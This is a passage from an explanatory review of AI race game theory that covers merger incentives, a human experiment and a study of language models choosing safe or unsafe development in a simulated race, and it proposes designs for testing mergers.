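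A merged project could try to solve this problem by denying outsiders access to its technology, which would make joining more attractive. But exclusion would also make losing the race worse for any rival that still refused to join, giving that rival more reason to hurry. Sharing the benefits with outsiders would give them less reason to hurry. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 10, raising the value of second place from 40 to 70 cuts the gain from accelerating alone from 18 to 9, which is enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium. But sharing more of the benefits would also give outsiders less reason to join.

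## Experiments that test the models

The predictions so far come from calculations about ideal players, but two 2026 studies put real players into a simple AI race. The players are people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Both adapt a game from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which simulated developers copy whichever strategies earn the most.

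### The race game

In each round, two companies simultaneously choose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moves a company 1 step forward and unsafe development moves it 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds and then ends with probability 0.2 after each round, so it takes nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied companies split them. Each company also earns 1 point per round if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If they differ, the unsafe company earns 2.4 points and the safe one earns 0.6.

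Only a company that wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of the company's choices that were unsafe. If the maximum is 60 percent, a winner that made unsafe choices in a third of the rounds faces a 20 percent chance.

These are one company's average earnings if each company makes the same choice in every round:

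| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

Unsafe development gives a higher payoff than safe development when the maximum risk is below 51.5 percent against a safe rival, or below 92.1 percent against an unsafe one. Theory therefore predicts only unsafe play below 51.5 percent, only safe play above 92.1 percent, and either outcome in between. The two studies use maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent, so neither tests a risk at which safe play is the only equilibrium.

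These thresholds assume that companies never change course. If they do, a company that is always safe is easy to exploit. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a rival that is unsafe once and safe afterwards wins by half a step. The rival faces only a 10 percent chance of a setback and earns 99 points on average instead of 59.

The human study therefore adds two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Constant unsafe play is then the only equilibrium outcome at 10 and 60 percent. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both companies to start safe and then copy each other, which keeps them safe throughout. This result depends partly on the game's odd feature of protecting the loser from setbacks. At 90 percent, a company that stays half a step behind an unsafe rival for nine rounds earns about 17 points, while the winner averages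 12.

### What people did

The researchers recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, of whom 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play safe more often at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. They added the 10 percent treatment later. In its main setting, the evolutionary model predicts unsafe play about 99 percent of the time at 10 percent risk, 98 percent at 60 percent risk and 2 percent at 90 percent risk. People were much more careful than the model predicts at low risk and much less careful at high risk. A version of the model with a lot of random behaviour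 fits their choices better. How much risk a participant accepted in a separate gamble didn't predict their choices in the race.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a participant chose unsafe development. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen unsafe development, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, enough to move a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. This fits the prediction that some laggards gamble. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance when they exclude first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe choice,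 the estimated effect reverses, with leaders slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option again.

The effect of a player's position in the race is also hard to separate from their willingness to take risks. Unsafe choices move a player ahead, so leaders tend to be people who were already taking risks. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning starting positions, as Kassab and Xie (2025) did for patent races in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*.

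Participants played for small stakes. They received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5, and the prize for winning the race was worth £2, so losing everything in a setback meant losing a few pounds. They were 28 years old on average, and 44 percent were from South Africa. People who run an AI company or a government programme have far more to lose and answer to others for their decisions. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that people react to a rival than it does about how much danger real developers would accept.

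### What language models did

*Humans Are More Diverse* ran the same two-company race with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. The share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People averaged 56 percent, close to GPT-5.4-nano, but behaved differently. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of people's choices but a weak predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's.

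The AI models also differed in how they responded to danger. As the maximum risk rose from 10 to 90 percent, Gemini 3 Flash's unsafe rate fell from 100 to 54 percent, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12 and 15 percent. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent. Its overall rate suggests that it was mostly safe at 60 percent too, which would fit the simple theory if the model chooses the better equilibrium whenever there are two.

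People varied more than copies of one model did. The researchers sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. A simulated race between copies of one model may therefore miss the unusually reckless or cautious players who could decide a real race.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a detailed test, another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 22 percent of questions about how a move changes the state of the race. The researchers also tested how prompts affected five of the seven models. Describing a company's executive as very risk-tolerant instead of very cautious raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. The results are therefore better evidence about particular models and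 prompts than about AI developers.

### What changed with more than two companies

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played races with three, four and five companies. The table shows how often they chose unsafe development, averaged over the three risk levels. The second column gives the maximum risk above which no company gains by being the only one to switch from always safe to always unsafe. These values extend the earlier calculation to more companies and are not a published result.

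| Companies | Risk needed for all to stay safe | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 14% | 55% |
| 3 | 69% | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 78% | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 83% | 22% | 84% |

In theory, safety is harder to sustain with more companies because a company that stays safe along with everyone else gets a smaller share of the prize, while a lone unsafe company still wins all of it. Han and colleagues likewise find in the original model that safe development spreads only when the risk is above 78 percent with two teams and 94 percent with five.

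The models' behaviour gives this prediction little support. Neither model became steadily less safe as the field grew from three companies to five. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafely much more often with three companies than with two, but the increase was similar at every risk level. If the thresholds explained the increase, it should be concentrated at 60 percent risk, where two companies can sustain safe play and three can't. But unsafe play also rose from 58 to 84 percent at 10 percent risk, where neither group can sustain safe play.

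The comparison also changes more than the number of companies. The two-company results come from a separate set of races, the prompts are longer when there are more rivals, and the payoffs differ. If every company is safe, each earns 1 point a round with two companies, 0.33 with three and nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* therefore doesn't treat the differences as an effect of group size.

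Even a cleaner experiment might not produce a general rule. *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* shows in theory that adding contestants can raise or lower effort, depending on how likely very lucky results are. The race game doesn't include this kind of luck, because the company with the most steps always wins.

### How to test a merger

Neither study lets players merge, and reducing the number of separate companies is not the same as merging them. The human results suggest a merger could help in one way, since people often responded to a rival's unsafe choice with one of their own, and a full merger leaves no rival. But participants also chose unsafely more than half the time when the maximum risk was 90 percent, even though two always-safe players would earn 59 points each and two always-unsafe players only 7. If they misjudged the danger, a single owner might make the same mistake.

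An experiment could separate these explanations by assigning pairs at random to three versions of the game:

- Two players control one company each and keep their own earnings.
- Two players control one company each but split the total equally.
- One player controls both companies and receives half of the total, so that the stakes per person stay the same.

The maximum risk should be about 30 percent, a level that neither study used. At that level, each separate company does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but a joint owner earns 118 points from two safe companies and 95 from two unsafe ones. At 10 percent, even a joint owner earns slightly more by making both companies unsafe. At 60 and 90 percent, two separate companies can already sustain safe play in the simple theory.

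Splitting the total should help less reliably than putting one player in charge. If both players choose safety, each gets 59 points and neither gains by switching. But if one is unsafe, the other gets 48 points by being unsafe too and only 45 by being safe, so both being unsafe also remains an equilibrium. Comparing the first two versions would measure the effect of sharing the prize, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of single control. If sole owners were still often unsafe, competition could not be the reason.

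Experiments on ordinary markets show how to add a merger partway through an experiment. In *Quality Competition and Hospital Mergers*, Han, Kairies-Schwarz and Vomhof (2016) had groups of three players run competing hospitals for 15 rounds. In some groups, the researchers then merged two hospitals and randomly chose one of their players to run both. The other groups kept three competitors for comparison. Average quality of care fell after the merger. This doesn't show that an AI merger would reduce safety, because the hospitals competed by offering better care, whereas companies in the race game compete by giving up safety.

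The same design would suit a partial merger of AI companies. The merged pair should keep both companies running, so that the payoffs don't change as they do in the language-model study. The outsider would then be as tempted as before to become the only unsafe company, and all three could stay safe only if the risk were above 69 percent, as before the merger. If the merger instead closed one company, leaving the other two to play the two-company game, the threshold would fall to 51 percent. Comparing the two versions would show whether closing a project matters.

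Theory may also predict merged players' behavior poorly. In *The Merger Paradox and why Aspiration Levels Let it Fail in the Laboratory*, Huck, Konrad and colleagues (2007) merged two firms in markets of three or four firms. The merged firms produced significantly more than their competitors, and the mergers were not unprofitable, contrary to the merger paradox. The paper's explanation is that players aim for a certain level of profit. A merged AI project might likewise keep racing to match what its partners used to earn. An experiment could detect this only if the players had competed before the merger.

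A further treatment should change who suffers from a setback. In both AI studies, a setback ruins only the company that caused it, so a merger could help only by ending the contest for the prize. If a setback wiped out every company's earnings, a merger would also remove the hazard externality. Testing the merger with both kinds of setback would show how much removing the externality adds to the merger's benefit.
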